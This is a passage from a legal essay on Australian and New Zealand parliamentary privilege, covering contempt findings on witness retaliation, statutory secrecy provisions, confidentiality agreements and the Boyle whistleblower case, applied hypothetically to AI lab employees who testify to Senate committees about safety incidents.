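These are the only successful complaints among the committee's nineteen reports between 1989 and 2009 on alleged interference with witnesses or penalties against them. Some of the failed complaints were probably weak, but the 55th report (1995) shows that a witness can prove harm and still lose. The committee found that the Royal Darwin Hospital had penalised Dr Philip Nitschke by failing to offer him an early contract for 1994 as a resident medical officer, and that a statement by a Northern Territory minister could be regarded as a threat to him. It found no contempt, however, because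 neither resulted from his appearance before a Senate committee. An AI researcher whose lab does not renew her contract would face the same difficulty, particularly if she had already criticised the lab elsewhere.

The accused person's state of mind can also defeat a complaint. Ducker and Westgate note in *The truth, the half truth and nothing like the truth* that in 1992 the committee stated as a general principle that people could commit a contempt even while acting lawfully and in good faith. In 1993 it emphasised the effect of charge F on the witness. According to the Australian Parliament, the committee now regards a culpable intention as essential. An employer who laid such a charge today out of ignorance might escape a finding, even though the witness would suffer just as much.

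The Senate has penalised contempt in only two years, 1971 and 2001, each time by reprimanding newspapers or their staff for publishing leaked committee material. Other legislatures have occasionally imposed tougher penalties. The Australian House of Representatives imprisoned two people in 1955 for trying to intimidate a member, and New Zealand's House of Representatives fined a television company in 2006 for penalising a witness.

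The Australian Parliament defends the Senate's restraint, explaining that offenders usually apologised or took other remedial action and arguing that a court would probably have convicted people whom a House would release with a warning. A quick apology may help a witness more than a fine, especially if her employer also reverses what it did. But an apology does not by itself restore a job, and leniency gives a large employer little to fear. The four witness cases took between seven and twenty-one months from the Senate's referral to its vote on the findings. By then a dismissed engineer would probably have had to find other work.

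Committees can do more for a witness before anyone retaliates. In 1984, after apparent threats to a witness, the Senate passed a resolution warning people not to improperly influence that witness. In April 2005, a committee placed similar warnings in local newspapers, according to the Australian Parliament. The chair of an AI inquiry could send a lab such a warning as soon as one of its employees agreed to testify. The letter would also make it harder for the lab to claim ignorance later.

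### Findings since 2001

A chapter by the Australian Parliament, with updates to late 2021, lists no Senate finding of contempt after 2001. Complaints about the treatment of witnesses continued. In 2009 the committee found no contempt in a case of possible interference or punishment, but suggested that committee chairs consider whether witnesses were getting adequate information. The Australian Senate's *Reports tabled* lists another investigation, in August 2017, into possible improper influence of a witness.

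The committee's more recent work has dealt little with retaliation against witnesses. The Senate Standing Committee of Privileges' *Completed inquiries and reports* lists nine reports from March 2020 to November 2025. Six concern people seeking to reply to remarks about them in the Senate, and none of the other three titles mentions a witness. One of those three reports concerned a government refusal to give a committee documents about naval shipbuilding. The Privileges Committee found no contempt but warned against a "creeping understanding" that people could ignore Senate orders, according to The New Daily (2022).

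A recent state case had a similar outcome. In October 2025 a committee of the New South Wales upper house reported on whether Racing NSW, the state's racing regulator, had tried to influence witnesses in an inquiry into the redevelopment of a racecourse. TTR AusNZ's *‘Chilling effect’* (2025) reports that the committee called the regulator's conduct "deeply inappropriate" and said it could have a chilling effect on potential witnesses, but did not find a contempt. Even if it had, the house has no general power to punish contempts.

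### People who give information to a senator

An employee may prefer to approach a sympathetic senator privately before committing to a hearing. The Senate has twice found that people committed a contempt by retaliating against someone for such an approach, but those findings did not settle whether the person who approached the senator had any immunity in court.

The 67th report (1997) arose from a defamation action by a man named Rowley against David Armstrong, who had given a senator information for use in the Senate. The Privileges Committee found that the main purpose of the action was to punish Armstrong for providing the information, and that suing him for this purpose was a contempt. It found that a threat of legal proceedings against a senator was not a contempt. The committee recommended that the Senate impose no penalty and let the defamation case take its course. It expressed no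 view on whether privilege would require a court to dismiss the case.

In April 2000, in Rowley v Armstrong, a judge of the Supreme Court of Queensland rejected the argument that the case should end because of delay and abuse of process. The judge also found that parliamentary privilege did not protect the information Armstrong had given the senator. The decision did not depend on this finding, and the Clerk of the Senate and a leading barrister criticised the reasoning. In September the Senate authorised its President to send a lawyer to assist the court if the claim went further, but Rowley did not pursue it. Armstrong never faced a trial, but he had been under threat of legal action for at least five years, as the threat had reached the Senate by August 1995.

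In the second case, the University of Queensland took disciplinary action against an employee, Dr William De Maria, for giving information to a senator, who had laid it before the Senate. In its 72nd report (1998) the committee found that the university had committed a contempt, and again recommended no penalty. The committee also considered whether De Maria was in contempt, and thought it would be unsafe to find that he was. A person who complains of a reprisal may therefore have to answer for their own conduct.

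A committee witness has a much firmer position than someone who approaches a senator, because section 16(2) expressly covers her evidence. The person who approaches a senator has to show a sufficient connection with parliamentary business. The Australian Parliament suggests that it could help if the person asked the senator to raise the matter in the Senate or a committee, or if the senator did so. An engineer should therefore make that request in writing when she hands over the information. But she cannot control what the senator does afterwards, and might be left with only qualified privilege.

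Other legislatures have faced the same problem. In 2006 the lower house of the Victorian Parliament resolved that a constituent's communication with a member was a proceeding in Parliament, and that a firm of solicitors had committed a contempt by threatening the constituent with legal action. The firm apologised. In *Staples v Freeman* (2022), the New Zealand High Court had to consider how far privilege affected a defamation judgment that rested partly on material a man had given to the politician Winston Peters.

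The Senate can protect documents more effectively once a senator has them. In 2016 the federal police were investigating an alleged leak from nbn co, the government-owned broadband company, to a senator. They seized material from premises the senator used, the home of an opposition staff member and, later, computer servers in Parliament House. The Privileges Committee found that the material was connected closely enough with parliamentary business to be privileged, and in March 2017 the Senate upheld the senator's claim. This kept the seized material out of the investigation and any later court case. But privilege would not necessarily hide the source, because an employer can still search its own email and access records.

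### Whether a dismissed witness can sue

Neither section 12 nor the contempt power gives any money to a witness punished for testifying. The fines go to the government, and the Australian Parliament's 1987 Act gives the witness no right to claim compensation or reinstatement. A dismissed engineer would have to rely on general employment law, or on a whistleblower statute if one covered evidence to a committee.

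Section 16(3) keeps out what the engineer told the committee, and it might also exclude some of the lab's internal messages. If a manager wrote in an email that her Senate testimony was the last straw, paragraph (b), read literally, would bar the engineer from using that email to prove the manager's motive, because it is evidence about her testimony.

A court might avoid this result by noting only that she appeared before the committee, and inferring the lab's motive solely from what the lab did and wrote. This seems the better reading, since Parliament can hardly have intended its privilege to protect people who punish its witnesses. But the point does not appear to be settled, and the engineer would have to argue it at her own expense.

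Even then, if a whistleblower statute required the witness to show reasonable grounds for her concerns, she would have to rely on something other than her evidence to the committee, such as messages she had sent inside the lab before the hearing.

Many lab employees would also testify from abroad, for example by video, where Australian law cannot protect them. Committees warn such witnesses about this, according to the Australian Parliament. The Senate would find it hard to punish an American parent company for dismissing one of them.

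### Witnesses who give false evidence

Because absolute privilege covers lies too, a manager could not sue an engineer who falsely told a committee that the manager had forged safety results. Only the House could punish her, even if she lied under oath, unless the Act that established the committee makes false evidence an offence. Some witnesses submit statutory declarations, which are formal written statements that normally expose the maker to prosecution if false. The Australian Parliament calls this an empty gesture when a witness prepares the declaration for a committee, because privilege prevents the prosecution. In the United States, prosecutors can charge congressional witnesses with perjury.

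The Australian Senate's written rules on false evidence are strict. A witness may not give evidence that she knows to be false or misleading in a material particular, or that she does not believe, on reasonable grounds, to be substantially true in every material particular. An engineer who only suspects that her lab hid an incident should therefore say that it is a suspicion.

Neither House seems ever to have found a witness in contempt for giving false or misleading evidence. Ducker and Westgate, two parliamentary committee officials whose examples run to late 2018, counted sixteen reports in which the Senate's Privileges Committee dealt explicitly with such an allegation. In ten, the committee found no culpable intention to mislead.

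A House of Representatives case shows how much room witnesses have to give ambiguous answers. In 1991 a committee asked Stephen Paddison of the State Bank of South Australia about the bank's published figures of A$2.5 billion in non-performing loans and about A$1 billion in losses. He replied that the bank was within ten per cent of that figure, though he knew of an internal memo that had projected A$3.48 billion and A$1.3 billion. Paddison apologised and said he had been thinking of net figures, while the memo gave gross ones. The House's privileges committee concluded that his answer was ambiguous and that he had not intended to mislead anyone. A lab executive could easily give a similar answer about how many safety tests a model had failed.

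The Senate's Privileges Committee cannot always establish the truth. In 2007 it considered a witness, Greg Maguire, who had repeatedly failed to support claims about an alleged inducement to a politician. The committee said one could conclude that he had probably given false or misleading evidence, but that such a probability was not a proper basis for a finding.

The evidence must also have improperly interfered with the committee's work. In 2018 a joint committee accused GetUp!, an Australian campaign group, of misleading it about the results of a survey. The Speaker of the House of Representatives agreed that the group had been unhelpful and at times misleading, but refused to give the complaint priority. He was not sure that the group had meant to interfere improperly, and the committee had still been able to do its work and report.

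This reasoning is too lenient on witnesses who lie successfully. Ducker and Westgate point out that misleading evidence can lead a committee to drop a line of questioning, and that the effect may be impossible to assess once the committee has reported. They also think committee members are more likely to misunderstand technical evidence. Both problems are serious in an AI inquiry, where only the lab may have the logs needed to check whether a witness told the truth.

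It still makes sense to require proof of intention, because few engineers would offer a committee their best guess about why a model misbehaved if an honest mistake could put them in prison. But the same requirement also protects their employers. In a case from the mid-1990s, a former employee accused Trust Bank Tasmania of misleading a Senate committee on whistleblowing. The Privileges Committee thought the bank's answers could have been more helpful and warned that withholding information can obstruct a committee as much as lying, but it made no finding of contempt.

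### How accused people can reply

The Senate gives people a right to reply instead of a right to sue. A committee must let people and companies answer damaging evidence unless the evidence is irrelevant and the committee removes it from the record. According to the Australian Parliament, this duty covers criticism that would usually support a defamation claim. An allegation that a safety manager was corrupt or negligent would qualify, but a claim that he had overlooked something or a disagreement with his testing methods probably would not.

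The accused has no automatic right to a hearing, and committees now regard a written response as enough in most cases. If the accused asks the committee to publish the response, fairness requires it to do so at least as widely as it published the accusation. The committee can refuse a response that makes irrelevant attacks on other people, and it can end the exchange if the two sides keep accusing each other.

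A separate procedure applies when a senator repeats the accusation in the chamber. The accused person can send a response to the President, and the Privileges Committee decides whether it is fit to publish in the official record. The committee may not investigate who is right. The procedure is for individuals, but the Senate has also accepted responses from directors and staff who said that criticism of their organisation had harmed them. The process can take as little as a day, as it did on 28 June 2001, when the Senate received, considered and published a response. Andrea Selvey sent a response on 8 December 2025 and the committee reported on 3 February 2026, according to the Senate Standing Committee of Privileges' *Person referred to in the Senate Ms Andrea Selvey* (2026).

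A right of reply is a weak substitute for a defamation case for a falsely accused manager. He can put his denial on the record, but he gets no damages and nobody rules that the accusation was false. It may be nearly enough for a lab, which has its own lawyers, press office and records. The lab's reply also has absolute privilege, so the lab could write that the engineer was incompetent or had invented the incident, and she could not sue. She could only reply in turn, until the committee decided it had heard enough.

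## The National Crime Authority dispute and confidential material

A lab employee who testifies about a safety incident will often reveal information that a statute or contract requires her to keep secret. The 1987 Act does not mention secrecy provisions or confidentiality agreements, so her protection depends on whether parliamentary privilege overrides them. The Senate and the federal government argued about secrecy provisions in 1990 and 1991, and the Senate won most of the argument. But both sides relied on legal opinions, and neither went to court. Confidentiality agreements have received even less attention.

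### The Authority and the committee that oversaw it

The National Crime Authority was a federal body that investigated organised crime. The Act that created it in 1984 also set up a joint parliamentary committee to oversee it, a provision the Senate added by amendment. Section 51 of the Act made it an offence for the Authority's officers to disclose information they obtained through their work, except in the course of their duties. When the committee asked for information, members of the Authority replied that section 51 prevented them from giving it and that they could be prosecuted if they did. At one stage they asked the government for immunity.

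Harry Evans, by then Clerk of the Senate, advised the committee in May 1990 that section 51 did not apply to evidence given to it. His main argument was that evidence to a committee has absolute immunity, which another statute can remove only by express words (Evans, 2009, *Parliamentary Privilege and Statutory Secrecy Provisions*). Section 49 of the Constitution gives the Houses the privileges of the British House of Commons until Parliament "declares" otherwise, and he thought a general ban on disclosure could not count as a declaration. The government's law officers had taken the same view in a joint opinion in 1985.

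Evans also drew two arguments from the 1984 Act itself. First, in the Federal Register of Legislation's *National Crime Authority Act 1984* (1984), section 51 did not mention the committee and came at the end of the Authority's administrative provisions, while a separate part, sections 52 to 55, dealt with the committee. Second, section 51 allowed officers to disclose information in the course of their duties, which arguably included helping the committee that Parliament had assigned to oversee them.

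The Solicitor-General disagreed in August 1990. According to the Parliament of Australia (1985), the Act did not authorise the committee to investigate particular criminal activity or reconsider the Authority's findings in an investigation. The Solicitor-General seemed to think section 51 had no effect while the committee stayed within these limits but applied in some way if it exceeded them.

Evans asked whether prosecutors could then charge an officer who had answered the committee's questions. If they could, a witness would lose her immunity because the committee had made a mistake about its own powers. If they could not, section 51 could not operate, because it only created an offence. Evans was a party to the dispute, but this is a good objection, and the government's lawyers do not seem to have answered it. In April 1991 the Attorney-General's Department argued that a different secrecy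 provision also limited what people could tell a committee, but conceded that they "probably" could not be prosecuted for doing so.

That concession is the most useful part of the dispute for a lab employee. The Authority's members wanted a lawful reason to stay silent, so the two sides argued mainly about whether a committee could make them talk. An engineer who volunteers information wants to know whether anyone can punish her for it, and the government never claimed that anyone could punish a witness for talking to a committee.

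A minister then contradicted the government's earlier position by producing another opinion from the same department, written in May 1990, which concluded that the Senate could require information despite a secrecy provision. Senators asked the government to settle its position, and on 16 August 1991 a minister tabled a second opinion by the Solicitor-General. According to the Parliament of Australia's *For the sitting period 13 to 22 August 1991* (1991), the Solicitor-General now accepted that a general secrecy provision does not apply to committees. But he maintained that a statute could alter privilege by "necessary implication", meaning that its other provisions would not make sense otherwise, and he thought the National Crime Authority Act might do so.

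The Authority's new head, Justice Phillips, had already proposed a compromise in February 1991, according to ACT Hansard (1991). Parliament would amend the Act so that section 51 did not apply before the committee, as long as the committee's members accepted a statutory duty of confidentiality. Ten years later Parliament amended the Act to deal with the committee's access to information (Federal Register of Legislation, 2001).

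Hull (1992) reported that the Senate's Privileges Committee had found that the Authority's former chairman, Peter Faris, and other members had also tried to prevent a colleague, Pierre Mark Le Grande, from giving evidence. The committee attributed this to a mistaken belief that the secrecy provisions overrode privilege, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Statutory Secrecy Provisions and Parliamentary Privilege*, and it did not find a contempt. The members were senior lawyers, and a lab's lawyers could make the same mistake about a confidentiality agreement. An employee who believed them might never contact a parliamentary committee.

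### Express words or necessary implication

The remaining disagreement, over whether a statute can affect privilege without express words, has never been resolved. A senator introduced a bill in September 1991 to declare that it cannot, but the Senate did not debate the bill. The Privileges Committee repeated in 2010 that express words are required. The Australian Government Solicitor wrote in 2017 that a statute could limit a committee's powers by express words "or probably also" by necessary implication.

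Court decisions offer a little support. The Australian Parliament cites a Queensland case, Criminal Justice Commission v Parliamentary Criminal Justice Commissioner (2002), as applying the principle that a parliament does not surrender part of its privilege by implication. It also notes that American courts have consistently refused to let secrecy statutes prevent Congress from demanding information. But those cases concern the legislature's power to obtain information, and congressional witnesses do not have the Australian immunity.

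The choice of test could affect many people. The Australian Law Reform Commission found 506 secrecy provisions in 176 pieces of federal legislation, including 358 criminal offences. An engineer can apply an express-words test herself by checking whether the relevant provision refers to Parliament. Under a necessary-implication test, she needs a lawyer to work out what the whole statute presupposes, and a government lawyer may disagree. Evans complained that the government's advisers could always find implications "invisible to mere mortals".

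Suppose a lab evaluates a model for an intelligence agency under a statute that makes it a crime to reveal anything about the work. The government could plausibly argue that the statute would be pointless if a contractor's staff could describe the work to any committee. The express-words test would defeat that argument. It is also the better rule for witnesses because they must decide what to say before any court has interpreted the statute.

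A provision can keep information from a committee if a witness or her advisers think it applies, even if it could not be used to punish her. Hickman (2013), in *Parliamentary privilege and statutory office holders*, describes a June 2012 hearing in Western Australia held by a committee that had investigated unsafe wooden power poles. The state's Auditor General refused the committee's requests for information at least 35 times because he read his Act as allowing him to give information only to certain other committees.

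### Laws that expressly limit what a committee can hear

Parliament can take the immunity away. In 2009 the government introduced a bill to standardise the secrecy rules in tax law. Under the bill, a tax officer who disclosed protected information could go to prison for two years. The officer could give the information to a committee only if the committee had requested it, the disclosure served the committee's functions and the committee took the evidence in camera. People outside the tax office who held the same information had no such exception, according to the Parliament of Australia's *The Provisions of Concern to the Committee*.

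The Privileges Committee objected that the bill would punish witnesses for their evidence, and that section 12 of the 1987 Act makes such punishment a crime. Treasury officials replied that the bill, as the newer law, would prevail. The committee's former chair answered that Parliament does not amend a "fundamental constitutional statute" by implication.

The committee also objected on practical grounds that an officer on trial might have a defence she could not present. She would need evidence that a parliamentary committee had asked for the information and needed it for its work, but section 16(3) of the 1987 Act would prevent the court from examining what that committee had been doing. The bill would not have protected taxpayers well either, because a committee could still have summoned the officer and published the evidence she gave in camera.

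Government officials could not name an occasion when a committee had received protected taxpayer information. In *Conclusions and recommendations* (Parliament of Australia), the Privileges Committee proposed either removing every reference to Parliament from the bill or declaring that the new rules did not affect disclosures to Parliament. The bill lapsed in 2010, and later that year Parliament passed a new version that dealt with the problem.

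An AI law could easily contain a similar clause. Governments that require labs to report safety incidents may promise to keep the reports confidential and make it a crime to disclose them. Unless the law contains an exception for Parliament, a regulator's employee who wanted to show a committee one of these reports would face the same uncertainty that the tax bill would have created.

Section 37 of the Auditor-General Act 1997 is a rare limit that became law. The Auditor-General must leave certain sensitive information out of public reports, such as information whose publication would unfairly prejudice a company's commercial interests. Section 37(3) adds that the Auditor-General "cannot be required, and is not permitted," to give that information to a House, a member or a committee. The government's advisers had argued that an earlier draft restricted the Senate's powers by implication,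 so the final version made the restriction explicit. The Attorney-General first used the section in June 2018 to issue a certificate keeping information out of an audit report.

This limit is much narrower than the one proposed in the tax bill. It restricts the Auditor-General and creates no offence for a witness. Section 37(3) would not prevent a government contractor's employee who knew the same facts from telling a committee.

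### Contracts and the duty of confidence

If a criminal statute cannot silence a witness unless Parliament has clearly said so, it would be odd if an employer could do it with a contract. The Australian Parliament says, in a passage about private arbitration, that it "would also appear not to be possible" for a contract to negate the immunity. But it cites no case, and no Australian court seems to have decided whether an employer can enforce a confidentiality agreement against someone who gave evidence to a committee.

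The nearest English decision is probably Bilston Corporation v Wolverhampton Corporation (1942), in which a judge refused an injunction to hold a council to its promise not to oppose a private bill in Parliament. However, the council was defending its own interests, whereas a witness is helping an inquiry. Refusing an injunction also does not rule out damages.

The Australian Parliament's tentative view is probably still right. An employee cannot sign away a privilege that belongs to Parliament, and section 16(3) would stop a lab from using her evidence to prove the breach. If the lab sued to punish her for testifying, the lawsuit might itself be a contempt, as the defamation action against David Armstrong was.

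Some agreements may be improper from the start. The Senate's resolutions forbid anyone to use the offer of a benefit to induce a person not to give evidence. If a lab learned of an inquiry and then offered a departing engineer a larger severance payment in exchange for silence, it could be in contempt. An ordinary confidentiality agreement signed on her first day, when nobody was thinking about a committee, is much less likely to be a contempt.

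A contract can still hurt her if the lab can enforce it without going to court. For example, her agreement might let the lab cancel her equity if she reveals confidential information. If the lab did so after the hearing, she would have to sue. Section 16(3) should help her, because it would make it hard for the lab to justify the cancellation by relying on her evidence. But the lab could ask the court to halt the case on the ground that privilege prevented it from defending itself fairly, and if the court agreed, the lab would keep the equity. The offence in section 12, which has apparently never been used, is only a weak deterrent.

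A damages claim for breach of confidence, which needs no written agreement, would fail for the same reason as a contract claim. The lab would therefore do better to seek an injunction before the hearing, when it could rely on her stated plans because she would not yet have given evidence.

A court would very probably refuse to order the witness to withhold the information from the committee, because that would prevent the committee from hearing her evidence, and because preparing a submission is already part of proceedings in Parliament. But it could order her not to give the information to anyone else. If the lab obtained an order forbidding disclosure to "any person", she would be wise to ask the court to add an exception for the committee before she testified.

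Privilege gives less protection to people who repeat her evidence. Section 10 of the 1987 Act protects fair and accurate reports of a hearing, but only against defamation claims. If a newspaper printed details of a training method and was sued for breach of confidence, it would need a different defence. The most obvious is that the information was no longer secret once she had described it in public.

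If that defence is right, the lab has lost its trade secret, competitors can read the transcript, and the lab has nobody to sue. This serious harm is the best argument a lab has against protecting every disclosure to a committee, regardless of its relevance to safety. American trade secret law gives a narrower immunity, which depends partly on the person making the disclosure in confidence. The Australian rule has no such condition and leaves it to committees to limit the damage.

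### Copied company files

A witness who only describes an incident is in a simpler position than one who brings the lab's files. The Australian Parliament extends the immunity to acquiring a document to submit it to a committee. But if the document already existed for some other reason, giving the committee a copy does not make its content privileged elsewhere. An incident log remains an ordinary company record on the lab's servers, and the lab can use it in court against anyone who leaks it.

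An engineer who copied logs five months before she heard of the inquiry would probably have no immunity for the copying. The lab could sue her over it, and the police might charge her. Neither could use her submission to the committee as evidence of how she acquired the files, but the lab's own access records might be enough to prove the copying.

An AI lab employee who gave logs to a committee would have less protection if she sent the same logs to a journalist. The lab could sue her over that disclosure and use its own originals to prove what the logs contained, without mentioning the committee.

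Many people would copy files for more than one reason, such as to inform a committee and to defend themselves if the lab dismissed them. The Australian Parliament expects courts to ask which purpose was dominant, as they do when a client claims legal professional privilege for a document. An engineer who downloaded four thousand files when only forty concerned the incident would struggle to show that her dominant purpose was to help the committee.

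It is also doubtful whether the immunity covers files that an engineer obtained by committing a crime, such as using a colleague's password. The Senate's guidance on acquiring documents does not distinguish lawful from unlawful methods. But the Senate accepts that prosecutors can charge a member who took a bribe to ask a question in Parliament, because the offence is taking the bribe, which they can prove without referring to the question. Prosecutors could similarly argue that the engineer committed her offence when she logged in. She could reply that gathering evidence, unlike taking a bribe, is part of helping a committee. A court might well be reluctant to accept this, since it would allow anyone to break into a computer system if they planned to tell a committee what they found.

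An engineer can avoid most of these problems by not copying anything. She can tell the committee which logs exist, what they are called and roughly what they contain, and the committee can then order the lab to produce them. This gives the lab time to alter or delete the logs, but it would find it hard to explain why logs she had described were missing.

### Richard Boyle and preparatory acts

The prosecution of Richard Boyle shows that whistleblowers can face charges over how they gather evidence. Boyle, a debt collection officer at the Australian Taxation Office in Adelaide, thought the office treated people who owed tax too aggressively. He complained internally before he went to the press in 2018. Prosecutors laid 66 charges against him in 2019 and later reduced them to 24, which concerned unlawfully gathering documents and recording conversations, according to InDaily's *Blow to tax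 office whistleblower as appeal rejected* (2024).

Boyle claimed immunity under the Public Interest Disclosure Act 2013, which protects federal officials who report wrongdoing. The District Court of South Australia rejected the claim in March 2023. The state's Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal in 2024, holding that the Act gave him no immunity for gathering evidence to support his disclosure, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *South Australian Court of Appeal rules whistleblowers have no immunity*. The Act protected a person for "making" a disclosure. As AAP's *Investigating not covered by whistleblower law* reports, Justice Lovell thought this word more naturally meant communicating the information.

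Boyle needed extra time to ask the High Court of Australia to hear a further appeal, but in *Boyle v Commonwealth Director of Public Prosecutions & Another* (2024) the court considered that the proposed appeal did not have sufficient prospects of success. He eventually pleaded guilty to four charges. On 28 August 2025, after facing the case for more than six years, he received a 12-month good behaviour bond and no conviction, according to Mondaq's *No criminal conviction for ATO whistleblower Richard Boyle*.

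The 1987 Act gives broader protection, because it covers acts incidental to a committee's business and mentions preparing a document. A court that followed the Boyle decision would therefore have less reason to separate a witness's evidence from the work that led to it. But the Act does not mention acquiring a document, so the Senate must rely on the general words. A judge who thought "preparing" meant only writing could still treat a downloaded file as Lovell treated Boyle's recordings.

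The 1987 Act also fits poorly with the way people usually become whistleblowers. If Boyle had collected his material for a Senate inquiry into debt collection, he would have had a fairly good claim to immunity. But he began by complaining to his employer, and lab employees generally do the same. They save a message or a test result because they are worried or expect their managers to deny the problem, and they think of a committee only after the lab has ignored them. By then they may already have done the copying that causes them the most legal trouble.

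In November 2023 the federal government published a consultation paper that raised the possibility of extending immunity under the whistleblower law to preparatory acts, according to Mondaq's *Boyle is facing prison for correctly blowing the whistle*. Such a reform would help officials like Boyle, but a lab engineer would need a similar provision for private employees.

### How committees handle commercial secrets

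Because privilege removes the lab's usual remedies, the lab has to rely on the committee to limit what becomes public. A Senate committee may ask only questions that are relevant and necessary to its inquiry. A witness can object to any question on any ground, including that the answer would reveal a trade secret. The committee must consider the objection. If it still wants an answer, it will normally hear it in camera unless it considers a public answer essential. Only the committee can insist on an answer, as the Australian Government Solicitor points out, so a witness pressed by one senator can ask the chair whether the committee requires her to answer.

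A lab employee could also ask to describe the incident and the lab's response in public and explain the details of the lab's security systems in camera. This division is sensible because the public can usually judge whether a lab behaved responsibly without knowing how to repeat the attack. But Senate committees must hear evidence in public when they examine the government's spending estimates, so a senator who raised an AI contract at one of those hearings could not offer to take the answer in private.

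Section 13 of the 1987 Act makes it an offence to disclose in camera evidence without the authority of the committee or its House. The maximum penalties are the same as for punishing a witness for giving evidence. The offence also applies to witnesses, so an engineer who has testified in camera could commit it by showing her submission to a reporter. Section 16(4) keeps in camera evidence out of court. But a senator who read a lab's secret aloud in the chamber would have absolute privilege, and only the Senate could punish him.

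The committee or the Senate can also publish the evidence later, even if the committee told the witness it would stay private. A House of Commons committee published Facebook's confidential documents in 2018 over the company's objections. A lab therefore cannot be certain that a secret will stay confidential, even if every senator present intends to keep it.

Dissenting reports create another risk, because a senator who disagrees with the majority may want to quote in camera evidence to explain why. Under the Senate's standing orders, the committee must first try to agree with the senator on what to disclose. If they cannot agree, the senator may still refer to the evidence as far as the reasoning of the dissent requires. The committee should warn the witness if practicable, let her object, and consider hiding her identity. The rule protects minority senators from a majority that wants to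 suppress embarrassing evidence, but it also lets one senator disclose part of a lab's secret.

A few committees offer firmer guarantees of confidentiality, which are set by statute. If a witness before the Public Works Committee asks to give secret or confidential evidence in private, the committee must agree, and it may not publish the evidence without her written consent. A lab might accept testimony more readily on those terms. But the witness decides whether to consent, so if she were an engineer rather than an executive, the lab still could not stop her from agreeing to publication.

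The Senate is much less willing to accept commercial confidentiality as a reason for not answering at all. Under a 2003 order, its committees will consider a claim that information is commercial-in-confidence only if a minister makes it and explains its basis, including any commercial harm that disclosure could cause. A committee may let officers of an independent statutory authority make the claim themselves. Officials therefore cannot withhold a contract with a lab just because it is marked "commercial-in-confidence".

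The order gives private companies no way to make such a claim. A lab's executive can object to a question or ask for a private hearing, but the committee decides whether the secret is worth protecting. That decision may be difficult, because often only the lab will have the expertise to judge how much harm disclosure would do, and it has an obvious interest in exaggerating. An engineer who knows the system could help the committee separate details that would help a competitor or an attacker from those that would only embarrass the lab.

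## New Zealand and Britain: whether to copy the Australian statute

New Zealand and Britain both have article 9, so they are a good test of whether another legislature needs a statute like section 16 of the 1987 Act. New Zealand copied most of the section in 2014, after judges had twice read privilege more narrowly than its Parliament wanted. Britain has considered a similar law but still relies on article 9 and judges' interpretation of it.

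### The official who briefed the minister

In November 2007 New Zealand's environment minister, Trevor Mallard, had to answer a parliamentary question about Erin Leigh, a former contractor who had resigned from his ministry over what she called political interference in an appointment. Lindsay Gow, a deputy secretary at the ministry, briefed Mallard orally and in writing, and Mallard then accused Leigh of incompetence in the House. She could not sue the minister for his speech, so she sued Gow for defamation. Gow argued that his briefing was part of proceedings in Parliament and had absolute privilege.

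Five judges of the Supreme Court of New Zealand unanimously rejected his argument in *Attorney-General v Leigh* (2011). They asked whether the House could do its work properly if officials in Gow's position had only qualified privilege. They took this test of necessity from an English case of 1839 and a Canadian case of 2005. The Speaker's lawyer had proposed a wider test, borrowed from the Australian Act, under which the briefing would be protected if it was reasonably incidental to the business of the House. The judges thought that test too uncertain. They also thought any test weaker than necessity would too severely limit the rights of people whose reputations had suffered.

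Gow would lose qualified privilege only if Leigh proved that ill will had been his main motive or that he had otherwise misused the occasion. The court thought this gave honest officials ample protection, especially if they explained the basis for a damaging statement and mentioned any doubts. It saw no benefit to Parliament in briefings written out of spite, which might lead ministers to give inaccurate answers. No one had shown the court that qualified privilege had caused problems.

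This reasoning is fairly persuasive when applied to a civil servant whose government supports him in court, as Gow's did. It is weaker for a lab engineer, whose own employer may sue her and question her motives.

The decision left the protection of evidence given at a hearing intact. The judges quoted the British case R v Chaytor (2010), which treats speech in committees as part of Parliament's core business. But a judge applying the necessity test could decide that a witness needed only qualified privilege for earlier steps, such as sending a draft submission to a colleague to check.

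Leigh was herself a whistleblower. RNZ's *Supreme Court ruling welcomed* reports that she could not afford to continue her case but was pleased that others in her position could sue. Her experience shows a drawback of extending absolute privilege to everyone who helps with parliamentary business. The privilege would protect lab employees who draft an executive's attack on a former colleague as fully as it protects the colleague's own evidence.

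### Parliament's reply

Parliament's Privileges Committee criticised the decision in June 2013. Its chair was Chris Finlayson, the Attorney-General, whose office had lost the case. The NZ Herald reported that the committee called it "unfortunate" that Parliament had to explain its own privilege to the courts. RNZ's *New privilege laws proposed* (2013) reported the committee's fear that officials would give ministers less candid advice and that the House would then receive less information.

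The Ministry of Justice's *Regulatory Impact Statement Parliamentary Privilege Bill* (2013) found no evidence for or against a chilling effect, though officials had little time to look for any. They expressed no preference between leaving the law alone and passing the proposed bill, and advised only against a complete code of privilege.

New Zealand's *Parliamentary Privilege Act 2014* overrode the Leigh decision. Fonua (2021), in *Attorney-General and Gow v Leigh*, called the Act a reactionary response that missed a chance to balance Parliament's needs against individual rights. On 13 November 2025, the *Parliament Act 2025* replaced the 2014 Act and restated most of its rules in plainer language.

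| Subject | Australia | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| Proceedings in Parliament: section 16(2) | Words and acts in the course of, for the purposes of, or incidental to parliamentary business, with four examples | The same definition and nearly the same examples, plus business that is "reasonably apprehended" |
| Forbidden uses in court: section 16(3) | Questioning or relying on truth or motive; questioning or establishing anyone's credibility; drawing inferences | The same three, plus proving any fact needed to establish liability, and supporting or resisting any remedy |
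| Evidence taken in private: section 16(4) | Courts may not admit it until the committee or House publishes it | The same |
| Permitted uses: section 16(5) | Interpreting Acts; questions about deadlocks between the Houses | Interpreting legislation; proving a historical fact without questioning the proceedings |
| Permitted prosecutions: section 16(6) | Offences against the 1987 Act or an Act that establishes a committee | Perjury, and bribery of ministers or members |

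The New Zealand text improves on the Australian one in several ways that would help a lab witness. Its reference to reasonably apprehended business should cover an engineer who writes an account of a safety incident because she expects an inquiry the House has not yet set up. It would not obviously cover an engineer who copied logs out of general worry. Like the 1987 Act, the New Zealand law mentions preparing a document but not acquiring one.

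New Zealand's ban on using evidence to establish liability is also clearer. Australia's section 16 leaves immunity from suit to article 9, whereas a New Zealand witness can point to words that stop a lab from proving its case with her testimony. A separate New Zealand section gives witnesses who testify on oath the same immunities as witnesses in court, but it does not cover unsworn evidence and other legislation can override it, so an engineer would do better to rely on article 9.

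The 2025 Act may also help an engineer who was dismissed for testifying. It expressly lets a court receive evidence of parliamentary proceedings to establish a historical fact, as long as nobody questions the proceedings. This gives her a firmer basis than the 1987 Act does for proving that she testified. But the 2025 Act forbids her lawyers to use what she told the committee to support a remedy.

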